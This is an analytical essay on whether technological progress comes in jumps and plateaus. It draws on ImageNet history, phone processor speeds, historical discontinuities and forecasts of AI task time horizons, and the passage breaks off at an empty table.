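This test is limited because the earlier trend consists of just two results. The organisers also changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and some more in 2012, so the competition was not quite the same each year. But AlexNet can be compared with the other 2012 entrants, which were tested on the same pictures. The best of them had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's, so without AlexNet the competition would have appeared to show no progress that year.

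The jump may have been larger than the error rates suggest. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) argues that the first system to reach a new level often uses far less compute than scaling up the old methods would have taken. Nobody has measured how much compute the older methods would have needed to match AlexNet.

On a logarithmic scale, the five years of refinement that followed brought more than four times as much progress as the jump. The previous winner's error rate was 1.6 times AlexNet's, and AlexNet's was 7.3 times SENet's. The refinement also took much more effort, as AlexNet's success attracted the people who made most of the later progress. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) counts 29 entries in 2012 and 172 in 2016.

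### Did the method reach its limit, or did the test?

By 2017 the error rate had fallen to 2.25%, so another drop as large as the one in 2012 was impossible. The competition ended that year, as ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) records.

Error rates on ImageNet kept falling after models passed human performance. The better of the two people who tried the test had an error rate of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94% and *Batch Normalization* reported 4.82%. Both came before ResNet, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits with being the first to beat people. In 2017, SENet made fewer than half as many mistakes as the better human annotator.

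Researchers also began to pay more attention to top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which a program's first guess is right. This left more room for improvement. AlexNet scored about 56%, and the best networks of 2018 scored about 83%. But a model could give a correct answer and be marked wrong because of problems with the official labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, examined the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to compare models. Each has a single label, although many show several objects, such as a desk with a monitor and a keyboard. Some categories are duplicates, including "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

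Beyer and colleagues collected the labels that various models proposed for these pictures. They asked five people which proposals were correct wherever the models disagreed with the official label. They counted a model's first guess as right if it matched any accepted label. The best models scored higher on this measure than the official labels.

They also found that some of the recent progress was not real. Among the weaker half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Part of the reason is that models had apparently learned which object the labellers tended to name when a picture showed several. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct answers would match the official label about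 30% of the time, but two strong models matched it 71% of the time.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested the same progress on 10,000 new pictures, which they collected by repeating the original procedure. Every model's accuracy fell, usually by 11 to 14 points, and the best model's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old pictures went with about 1.1 points on the new ones. This suggests that developers had not merely tuned their models to the old test, since the newest models should then have lost the most accuracy.

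The size of that drop may not mean much, because later research cited by Beyer and colleagues traced it to a bias in how the new pictures were selected. The stable ranking is better evidence, and it shows that the models had not simply memorised the answers to one test. It is also compatible with the findings about labels. Recht and colleagues labelled their pictures the same way as the originals, so a model that had learned the labellers' habits could benefit on both sets.

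The results therefore flattened partly because the top-5 error rate was approaching zero and faulty labels distorted the remaining top-1 errors. But the method still had room to improve on this task, since even the best models in 2020 got about 9% of the pictures wrong when scored against corrected labels.

### What went on improving

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

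| Network | Compute saving compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet, first version | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet | 44-fold |

This is equivalent to halving the required compute about every 16 months. Over the same period, the improvement in computer chips known as Moore's law would have cut costs 11-fold. The savings came from several refinements, including shortcuts like ResNet's, sparser connections between layers, and better choices of network size. The original AlexNet run also continued long after the network had nearly stopped improving. Compared with a shorter run, the saving would have been 30-fold.

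The figure depends on the accuracy target chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an easier or harder target could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten, because old networks can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may never reach a hard one. Using their own method, which fits one formula to many networks at once, they estimate that the required compute halved every nine months, with a range of 4 to 25 months.

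Accuracy also rose without more computation. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) compares networks that need about as much computation per picture as AlexNet. Their top-1 accuracy rose from 56.5% in 2012 to 79.1% in 2019, so a phone or camera could run a much more accurate network on the same hardware.

Harder tasks also had more room for improvement. In the competition's object detection task, a program had to find and outline every object from 200 categories. On the organisers' measure, where 100% is perfect, the best score rose from 23% in 2013 to 66% in 2016 and 73% in 2017. A forecaster who followed only the classification error would have seen almost no progress in image recognition in 2016 and 2017, while the best detection score rose by seven points in 2017 alone.

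### Vision transformers

In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which applies the design behind the GPT models to pictures. It cuts a 224×224-pixel picture into 196 squares and applies attention to them as if they were tokens of text, so it can relate opposite corners of the picture in its first layer. A convolutional network needs many layers to do so.

The disadvantage is that a transformer has to learn from examples that neighbouring pixels usually belong together, while a convolutional network has this assumption built in. When Google's researchers trained vision transformers on the competition's pictures alone, the transformers did slightly worse than ResNets of similar size, but they did better when first trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. Vision transformers also need enough compute. Erdil and Besiroglu report that when Karpathy gave a miniature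 one only as much compute as LeCun's 1989 network, it performed poorly.

Convolutional networks had not stopped improving, although the switch to transformers looks like one S-curve taking over from another. In 2022, researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, started with a ResNet and adopted training methods and design choices from transformers one at a time, without adding attention. The result, ConvNeXt, roughly matched vision transformers of similar size on ImageNet. Part of the transformers' lead had therefore come from refinements that worked just as well in the older design. Since then, accuracy seems to have depended more on the amount of data and compute than on the choice between the two designs. Transformers also have a practical advantage, because the same design can handle text and pictures in one model.

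### How good is the comparison with language models?

*Why LLM Advancements Have Slowed* compares convolutional networks with large language models by the data they relied on. A collection of handwritten digits made LeNet possible, ImageNet made AlexNet possible, and Common Crawl made large language models possible. Meanwhile, the video game industry had paid for decades of work on graphics chips. The essay argues that AI developers used up these inherited resources within a few years, that no comparable ones are on the way, and that future gains will be slow and incremental.

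The essay concluded that progress in language models had stalled, which was true of OpenAI's pretraining. But it mentioned o1 mainly as a slower and more expensive workaround, whereas reasoning models went on to speed up progress without another huge archive.

The two fields are more alike in other ways. In both, progress stopped showing on an old test but still showed on newer or harder ones. Many small changes also added up to large savings in compute. These savings have been faster for language models, at about threefold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for convolutional networks in Hernandez and Brown's figures. Early success also brought many more people and much more money into both fields.

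The comparison with AlexNet is weakest as an argument that GPT-4 was the main advance in language models. Unlike AlexNet, GPT-4 was not years ahead of its trend. Even if the two were comparable, the history of image recognition would be a reason to expect more progress after GPT-4 than before it, because the two largest proportional falls in the error rate came two and three years after AlexNet. For GPT-4, that would mean 2025 and 2026.

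The tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. An ImageNet classifier chooses from a list of 1,000 categories, and once it nearly always chooses correctly, it can improve only a little. Language models write programs, prove theorems and carry out tasks that take people days. They may reach the limit of any one of these, but there is no single score at which they would have reached the limit of them all.

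The competition's rules limited progress because its main results came from a fixed set of about 1.2 million training pictures, so competitors could improve the network but not the data. Language model developers have been free to enlarge both, and log loss has fallen along a fairly predictable curve as they did.

Once researchers in image recognition abandoned those rules, they relied more on scale too. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to a 50-layer ResNet to better algorithms and the rest to compute. From AlexNet to a large vision transformer, they attribute 44% to algorithms, 44% to compute and 12% to data. The computation needed to classify one picture rose more than 700-fold from AlexNet to EfficientNet-L2, one of the largest convolutional networks. Such increases in scale could bring only small gains on ImageNet, because the best models already classified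 most of its images correctly.

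## What do phones and other technologies show about jumps and plateaus?

Smartphones are the most familiar example of a technology that leapt forward and then seemed to stall. Improvement in their processors slowed, but only years after users had stopped being impressed by new models. Across a wider range of technologies, large jumps are uncommon, and they have more often led to faster progress than to a plateau.

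### The phone comparison

The Economist's *Faith in God-like large language models is waning*, published in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release, compared the early days of ChatGPT to the launch of the iPhone in 2007 and newer models to "ho-hum phone upgrades". It said GPT-5 had created less excitement than people expected from the iPhone 17, which Apple was about to unveil. The article also described companies that choose small, cheap models for routine work because, according to David Cox, who leads research on AI models at IBM, an HR chatbot doesn't need to know advanced physics.

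In *My new iPhone symbolises stagnation, not innovation*, the technology columnist John Naughton (2024) had predicted a similar fate for AI a year earlier. He had just replaced a five-year-old iPhone 11 with an expensive iPhone 15. He found the camera significantly better but still saw the new phone as a symbol of stagnation.

In *AI models are having their iPhone moment. What's Next?* (om.co, June 2026), the technology writer Om Malik accepts this history of the phone but not the conclusion about AI. He recalls that cameras, screens and mobile networks improved dramatically for three or four years after the first iPhone, and says people began to notice a plateau between 2013 and 2015. He thinks they were right, because each year's phone improved by less. He argues that AI models are still improving fast, and that people are losing interest only because the models are becoming infrastructure.

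Malik prefers the comparison with fibre-optic cables. In the mid-1990s, the internet's long-distance connections ran at 45 megabits per second. Engineers then learned to send many signals down one fibre at once, each in a different colour of light. Modern equipment can carry 51.2 terabits per second on a single pair of fibres, more than a million times as much. Few people outside the industry paid attention to this improvement, although video streaming depends on it.

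### How fast did phone processors improve?

Processor speed is easier to measure than design or convenience, so it offers a test of Malik's claim that progress in phones slowed down. Halpern, Zhu and Reddi, in *Mobile CPU's Rise to Power*, measured ten Android phone processors released between 2009 and 2015. For iPhones, the usual test is Geekbench, a program that times a phone on a set of computing tasks. A phone with twice the score does the same work in about half the time, so percentage changes in the score can be read as changes in speed. The table compares single-core speed, which is how fast one of a chip's processing units works alone.

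| Period | Phones compared | Total gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | Motorola Droid to Samsung Galaxy S6 | 10-fold | 47% | 1.8 years |
| 2015–2019 | iPhone 6S to iPhone 11 Pro | about 3-fold | about 30% | about 2.5 years |
| 2019–2025 | iPhone 11 Pro to iPhone 17 | 2.3-fold | 15% | 5 years |

These figures are rough. Halpern and colleagues ran five benchmarks, and the tenfold gain in the first row is for two of them. They also report an average gain of 32% per generation, which would compound to only about fivefold over six yearly generations. Notebookcheck's *2025 vs 2015 iPhone* relies on scores compiled by a Reddit user, in which the iPhone 17 is close to 600% faster than the iPhone 6S, or nearly seven times as fast. EveryMac lists a score of 1,711 for the iPhone 11 Pro, and a test result on Geekbench's website gives 3,898 for an iPhone 17. The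 second row follows by division.

Scores from different versions of Geekbench are not comparable, but EveryMac also lists the iPhone 11 Pro and the 2024 iPhone 16 on two older versions. Scores rose about 12% a year on both, close to the 15% in the table. Malik is therefore right that improvement in phones slowed. Their speed took less than two years to double at first and about five years by the end.

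"Stagnation" is still too strong a word. The A17 Pro chip in Naughton's new phone scored 2,867 in the same Geekbench comparison, about two thirds more than the chip in his old one. In *iPhone Geekbench scores by CPU*, the programmer Marco Arment (2014), disappointed by that year's iPhone chip, wrote that "the party might be ending" for mobile processors. In the ten years after the next iPhone came out, single-core speed rose nearly sevenfold.

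Whether progress in phones slowed depends on how the gains are counted. iPhones gained roughly 290 Geekbench points a year from 2015 to 2019 and 365 a year from 2019 to 2025, so progress sped up on a linear scale. But annual percentage growth fell by half, and the time saved each year fell even more. Suppose a web page takes four seconds to load on an iPhone 6S and its load time depends only on processor speed. It would take 1.3 seconds on an iPhone 11 Pro and 0.6 seconds on an iPhone 17. The user would save 2.7 seconds over the first four years and 0.7 seconds over the next six.

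The slowdown came mainly from limits on heat and battery life. From the Droid to the Galaxy S6, clock speed rose 3.5-fold, and the work done per clock cycle rose almost threefold. Phone makers achieved this quickly by borrowing designs that desktop computers already used. But the power a single core drew at full speed rose from about 0.5 watts in 2012 to around 1.5 watts in the following years, and a phone cannot get rid of much more heat than that. By 2016, Halpern and colleagues thought designers had already used most of the easy improvements. From the iPhone 11 Pro to the iPhone 16, clock speed rose by only half.

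Halpern and colleagues expected designers to turn to specialised parts of the chip, and recent iPhones fit that prediction. Six Colors (2025) found that single-core speed rose by only 3% from the A18 Pro chip to the A19 Pro, the smallest gain in years. It also found that the A19 Pro's graphics score was 65% higher than that of the A17 Pro two years before, or 28% a year. That is almost as fast as the processor improved in the late 2010s, so whether the chip appears to have reached a plateau depends on which part is measured.

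### When did users stop noticing?

Halpern and colleagues also asked 25,478 people how satisfied they were with phones of different speeds. The researchers recorded someone using an app, then replayed the same taps on a Samsung Galaxy S5 with its processor slowed to various speeds or some of its cores switched off. Each participant watched one video of a replay and rated the phone's responsiveness from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). The apps included seven ordinary ones and five demanding ones of a kind the researchers expected to become common. The table gives average ratings for two ordinary apps and a demanding one.

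| Clock speed | Angry Birds, one core | YouTube, one core | Fractal animation, four cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 GHz | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 GHz | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1.0 GHz | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 GHz | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 GHz | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 GHz | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

Satisfaction with Angry Birds rose until the processor ran at about 1 GHz. Making the processor two and a half times as fast after that had no clear effect, since differences of less than about half a point may be due to chance. Satisfaction with YouTube levelled off at 1.5 GHz. The fractal animation never became satisfactory, even on the newer Galaxy S6. People were satisfied when the researchers showed them the demanding apps running on a desktop computer, so a faster phone would have pleased them too.

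Matching these speeds to real phones shows that the processors of 2009 and 2010 left people dissatisfied with every app. Those of 2011 and 2012 were good enough for simple games, web pages and video, and a game with elaborate graphics needed a processor from 2013. Satisfaction with most uses of a phone therefore levelled off between 2011 and 2013, shortly before Malik says people noticed a plateau. Processor speed kept growing by about 30% a year until 2019. People got bored before that growth slowed, so Malik is wrong to say that one tracked the other.

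Researchers who design these chips know about the gap. The fourth of ten commandments for their field, published by SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, is not to presume that better chip designs make users more satisfied. *Technology Evolution* (2012), which discusses the gap from the seller's side, describes a stage in which consumers are already satisfied and performance keeps rising at a stable price, and says this is most common in digital technologies.

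How long people keep their phones could be another sign of what they notice. Malik writes that people used to upgrade every year and that nearly a quarter now wait three or four years, but he gives no source. Longer waits could have other causes, such as higher prices or sturdier phones.

### How common are jumps?

A single product can't show what usually happens after a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. It measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year and is now 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead. AI Impacts counts only jumps of at least ten years, and neither AlexNet nor GPT-4 comes close to that.

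The researchers found 88 such jumps in 20 of the 38 trends. Most departed from trends that were too irregular to predict. Only ten events clearly put a measure more than a century ahead of its trend. They include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. Even in this sample, such events produced only about 14% of all progress.

AI Impacts found a clear jump of a century or more of progress in 32% of the trends it studied. The true share is probably lower, because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* examined 50 technologies and found 12 big jumps. The post assumes that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' test, which gives 8%, and says even this is probably too high.

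*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 15 of the trends sharply changed their growth rate at some point, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. The best-known example is superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Until the 1980s, the highest temperature at which any superconductor worked rose by 0.4 degrees a year. In 1987 a ceramic material put the record 140 years ahead of the trend, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, but it is the opposite of what the theory of jump, refinement and plateau predicts.

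Some jumps did lead to plateaus. After the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Its owners never filled its holds and sold it after years of losses. In both cases someone spent far more on size than most builders had reason to, which may be why it took so long for anyone to build something larger.

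Other jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner. Aeroplanes then improved steadily for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles required. When one did, in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best ship. Someone who had followed the range of aeroplanes could have seen this jump coming. All-or-nothing tests of language models produce jumps in the same way.

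The size of a jump also depends on the measure, and sometimes on the assumed trend, as these examples from AI Impacts show.

| Event | Where it was a large jump | Where it was a small jump or none |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph | Sending 140 characters: 2,085 years ahead | Sending more than about 1,400 words: slower than a ship |
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per kilogram: about 7,000 years ahead | Cost of the same explosive power: not clearly lower |
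| The *Great Eastern* | Size, if ships had been growing exponentially: about 400 years ahead | Size, if their growth had been accelerating: 11 to 13 years ahead |

Grace found that jumps were most common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. These trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for all the others. Measures of an activity's main purpose were smoother. The capacity of transatlantic cables, which is close to Malik's example, had no jump of ten years' progress or more. Chess programs improved so evenly from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out.

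### Steps or steady growth?

Researchers who study ordinary technologies disagree about whether progress is smooth. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested several formulas on 25 technologies in six markets. Their own formula, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays flat until the next improvement, then jumps, and it predicts the length of the wait and the size of the step separately. It gave better forecasts than exponentials or the usual S-curves.

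They also found that technologies that had improved many times before usually kept improving in small steps with short waits, while those with long waits kept making large steps. A long flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a technology will not improve again. In a later article, Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stopped improving and fell behind arc-discharge lamps. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved enough to take the lead again.

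Nagy, Farmer and colleagues found a more orderly pattern in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected 10 to 39 years of data for each of 62 technologies, including computer memory, aluminium and beer, and measured progress by the inflation-adjusted price of one unit. For various past dates, they fitted each formula they were testing to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

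The two most important formulas were a generalised Moore's law, in which cost C falls exponentially with time t, and Wright's law, in which it falls with cumulative production x, the number of units ever made:

C = a · e^(−mt) (Moore) and C = b · x^(−w) (Wright).

Wright's law made slightly better forecasts, but the two were nearly equal because production in almost every industry had grown exponentially. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year and cost falls by 10% a year, production doubles about every two years and cost falls by about 20% with each doubling. Both formulas fit these figures perfectly.

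Wright's law and Moore's law differ when production stops growing at a constant rate. If its growth sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law and at the same rate as before under Moore's law. If production instead stopped growing, cumulative production in this example would take 3.5 years to double, then seven, then 14, because the industry's past output equals 3.5 years at its current rate. Under Wright's law, each 20% cost reduction would take as long as the doubling, so steady progress would turn into something like a plateau. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues could not settle which law is right, because they had too few examples of production that did not grow exponentially. Their study also shows little about technologies in decline, since annual production rarely fell much in their data.

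Nagy and colleagues say that the fit of the exponential ranged from very good to rather poor. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, allow for such irregularities by treating cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, cost changes by a typical percentage plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new level. After an unusually good year, the forecast is therefore normal progress from that level rather than a return to the old trend line.

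These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Sood and colleagues tracked the performance of individual technologies, which stays the same until someone introduces a better version. Nagy and colleagues tracked the average price of an industry's output, which many firms can lower a little every year. The length of the period matters too, since a technology that improves in rare steps can appear to improve steadily over 30 years but not at all over three.

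### The airspeed record

The aircraft speed record includes a jump, a faster trend and a lasting plateau. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers the official records from 1903 to 1976. For the first half-century, the record rose by an average of 26 km/h a year. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set a record 19 years ahead of that trend. From then to 1965, the record rose by 208 km/h a year, eight times as fast as before.

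That added almost 1,900 km/h in nine years, more than half of the final record of about 3,500 km/h. Nobody has beaten that record in the 50 years since it was set in 1976. An analyst in 1965 who looked only at the curve would have had no reason to expect progress to stop so soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out that people with more knowledge could have predicted it. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next type of engine.

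The plateau also depends on what counts as an aircraft, because the record covers only crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. In 1957, a year after the Fairey Delta 2's flight, the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile. Grace puts the speed of such early missiles at about 11,000 miles an hour, or 18,000 km/h. Governments were willing to pay for that speed in a weapon but not in a crewed aircraft.

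Computer chips also improved through a sequence of technologies, but for longer. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law as the sum of many overlapping S-curves, each from a different innovation. Chip makers used the law to plan their research, so the next innovation was usually under way before gains from the last one ran out, whereas no one had a comparable reason to keep planning faster aircraft.

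### Are language models like phones?

Language models are most like phones in tasks where users are easily satisfied. A faster chip adds little to a phone that already runs Angry Birds smoothly, just as a cleverer model adds little to a chatbot that already answers questions about holiday leave correctly. The companies in The Economist's article that choose small models have tasks of this kind. Their choice is good evidence of what they need, but not of whether the best models are still improving.

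The Economist's choice of starting point also undermines its conclusion. Its article appeared less than three years after ChatGPT. The equivalent point for the iPhone is the spring of 2010, before the release of the iPhone 4, which Malik remembers being astounded by. Phone processors were then improving faster than in any other period in the table. If ChatGPT is comparable to the first iPhone, most of the improvement should still have been to come in 2025.

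The comparison is weaker for more demanding work. A phone has a fairly settled set of uses, so each improvement adds less. Language models have taken on new kinds of work as they improved, from short answers to software projects that take people days. In this newer work, users are closer to the people who watched the fractal animation and were still dissatisfied with the fastest phone available.

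Engineers also know what limits a phone. It has to fit in a hand, last all day on a battery and stay cool without a fan. Nobody can calculate a similar limit for language models, because nobody fully understands why they improve with scale or knows how many training methods remain to be found. This weakens the phone argument, which depends on a known kind of limit being close, but it isn't evidence that the limit for language models is far away.

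The doubling time for phone processors lengthened from under two years to about five, while the doubling time for METR's time horizons shortened from about seven months to less than four. A slowdown like the phone's would lengthen METR's doubling time, and there was no sign of that by late 2026. But this doesn't rule out a plateau, since the airspeed record was rising faster than ever only about a decade before it stopped rising for good.

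## What does the pattern imply for forecasting?

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of progress. Two growth rates that each fit part of METR's record give time horizons that differ more than ninefold after two years. If progress levelled off now instead, the fastest forecast would be about 50 times too high by then.

### Three paths from one starting point

Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models in METR's November update, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. According to Naam, the writer Benjamin Todd got a similar figure, 30 to 40 hours, from Anthropic's capability index. The table starts from an assumed 50% time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and extends it in three ways.

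The slow path uses METR's original doubling time of seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The fast path uses the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, or tenfold growth a year. The third path is a logistic curve that doubled every 3.6 months at first and has just reached its inflection point, at half its ceiling of 80 hours. That ceiling is invented to illustrate a plateau that begins now.

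| Path | November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 40 hours | 127 hours | 403 hours | 4,060 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 40 hours | 72 hours | 131 hours | 431 hours |
| Ceiling of 80 hours | 40 hours | 61 hours | 73 hours | 79 hours |

On the fast path, models in late 2028 would succeed at half of the tasks that take one person two working years. On the slow path, they would have the same success rate on tasks that take about eleven weeks, a level the fast path reaches in just over a year.

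Mixed paths are possible too. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 revision, predicts that growth will fall back from tenfold a year to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning should take up too large a share of compute spending to be scaled up cheaply. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet. One more fast year followed by a slow one would give about 1,320 hours in late 2028, or eight months of work.

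All these projections assume that each doubling of task length is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this is untrue for part of METR's range. If going from one week to ten is harder than going from four hours to forty, the time horizon will grow more slowly even if models improve as fast as before.

### Which measurements would tell the paths apart?

May 2027 will be too early to distinguish the slow path from the plateau, because their projected horizons, 72 and 61 hours, differ by less than METR's usual margin of error. By November 2027, a horizon above about 230 hours would best fit the fast path, and one below about 100 hours would best fit the plateau. A single model's measured horizon can easily be off by a factor of two, so a confident conclusion would require results from several models.

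METR may struggle to make that measurement. If it paid three people to do each of 20 400-hour tasks, the work would take 24,000 hours, more than nine times as long as all the timed attempts behind its original task suite.

Very long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones, because they can be divided. A team can split a six-month software project into parts, and so can a group of AI agents, but five people can't usefully share an hour of debugging. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has suggested that many long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, a model that reliably handles two-week tasks could soon handle much longer ones, and its time horizon would increase sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

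Other measurements don't require very long tasks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. METR finds very similar trends for the 80% and 50% horizons, so this rule can roughly convert the paths above into index scores. The last column projects success on real work by applying the three growth rates to the 35% success rate of OpenAI's agents in October 2026, assuming that success falls off with task length as it did then.

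| Path | 50% time horizon, November 2027 | Record ECI score, November 2027 | OpenAI's success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours, October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 403 hours | 191 | 71% |
| Doubling every 7 months | 131 hours | 183 | 54% |
| Ceiling at twice today's horizon | 73 hours | 178 | 45% |

The index scores are consistent with past progress, since the ECI rose by about 8 points a year when the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. A record near 190 within a year would therefore be strong evidence against a plateau on benchmarks. OpenAI's figure for success on real tasks is a separate test. If it stayed below 50% while the index reached 190, the fast trend would be real but would matter less for work than the benchmarks suggest.

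### Why is a turning point hard to call in advance?

On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached. If the growth rate has fallen by 10% from its original value, the curve is at 10% of its ceiling. A forecaster can therefore estimate the ceiling by dividing the current level by the fractional slowdown, but small errors in the measured growth rate lead to much larger errors in the estimated ceiling.

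Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and originally doubled every 3.6 months. A forecaster who now measures a doubling time of 4.0 months would conclude that growth has slowed by 10% and put the ceiling at 400 hours. With a measurement of 3.8 months, about six days shorter, the forecaster would put it at 760 hours, and with 3.6 months would find no ceiling. METR can't measure doubling times nearly that precisely, since the range around its first estimate was 78 days wide.

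Official forecasters have repeatedly been too early in predicting that growth would level off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra of solar power forecasts from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. In edition after edition, the agency projected that annual solar installations would level off or even fall, but they kept growing. The agency describes its main projections as scenarios in which governments keep to their stated policies. That is a fair defence, but it also helps explain the error, because policies kept changing and panels kept getting cheaper.

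The United Nations made a similar mistake with birth rates. In countries where they were falling steadily, it kept predicting too early that the fall would slow. Alexander, who wrote the essay, accepts that the fall must slow eventually and may have done so in South Korea in 2025, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

Analysts make such errors partly because they can list the current causes of growth and work out how each will run out, but can't list replacements that nobody has invented.

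Alexander chose examples of trends that lasted longer than forecasters expected, so the examples can't show how often this happens. In 2009, anyone who projected Spain's past economic growth forward ten years would have been far too optimistic. The growth of the space programme didn't last either. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls that NASA's share of the US federal budget grew tenfold in its first three years and fourfold in the next four, then fell by half within five years and never recovered. People who expected bases on the Moon had extended a trend that depended on spending without asking how long the spending would last.

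### How long does a trend of unknown cause last?

If nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander suggests assuming that it will last about as long again as it already has, a default known as Lindy's law. He compares this to finding a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely, but if it was 100,000 years ago, arriving just before the next one would be an extraordinary coincidence.

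The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let a be its age and T its total lifetime. The share of its life that has passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next y years if T is less than a + y, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + y). The probability of that is

P(ends within y years) = 1 − a/(a + y).

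Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under the formula, the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/(7 + 2), or 22%. The chance reaches 50% after another seven years, equal to the trend's current age, so that is the median forecast. The average is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to extremely long lifetimes.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend is said to have begun.

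| Trend | Start | Age in December 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks since AlexNet | 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Language models since GPT-2 (Alexander's dating) | 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth on the ECI | April 2024 | 2.7 years | 43% |
| Faster growth at Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.2 years | 63% |

Someone who dates the trend from the speed-up in 2024 therefore gets about twice Alexander's probability. Both figures can be right, because they are about different trends. Neither 22% nor 43% is the probability of a plateau, because the rule gives the chance that a trend changes in either direction. If the faster pace since 2024 ended, progress might return to the earlier pace or speed up again.

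The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people ask how long a trend will last when something draws their attention to it, such as a spectacular new model or a sudden disappointment. Alexander himself wonders what the underlying probability distribution even means in the case of AI.

A more serious objection is that we know too much about AI to forecast it as if we knew nothing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Seven more years at that rate would multiply it by about 610, so a company that spends $10 billion a year today would be spending about $6 trillion. The overall trend might last that long, but spending almost certainly could not keep growing that fast.

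The rule is most useful for checking confident claims that the trend will end soon. Alexander argues that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some level should either model the causes or explain why the rule does not apply. People who are confident that the trend will continue for 20 years should have to do the same.

### Forecasting from the causes

The alternative is to forecast each cause separately and combine the results. Genewein and colleagues put yearly growth at 1.5-fold for computing power per dollar and threefold for the efficiency of training methods. Multiplying these figures by the growth in spending gives about 11-fold yearly growth in effective compute, the amount of compute that would have been needed for the same result with unchanged methods.

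We can estimate the possible effect on the time horizon by making two assumptions. The first is that this 11-fold growth produces the horizon's current doubling time of 3.6 months. The second is that halving the growth rate of the logarithm of effective compute also halves the growth rate of the logarithm of the horizon.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth in time horizon | Doubling time |
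|---|---|---|---|
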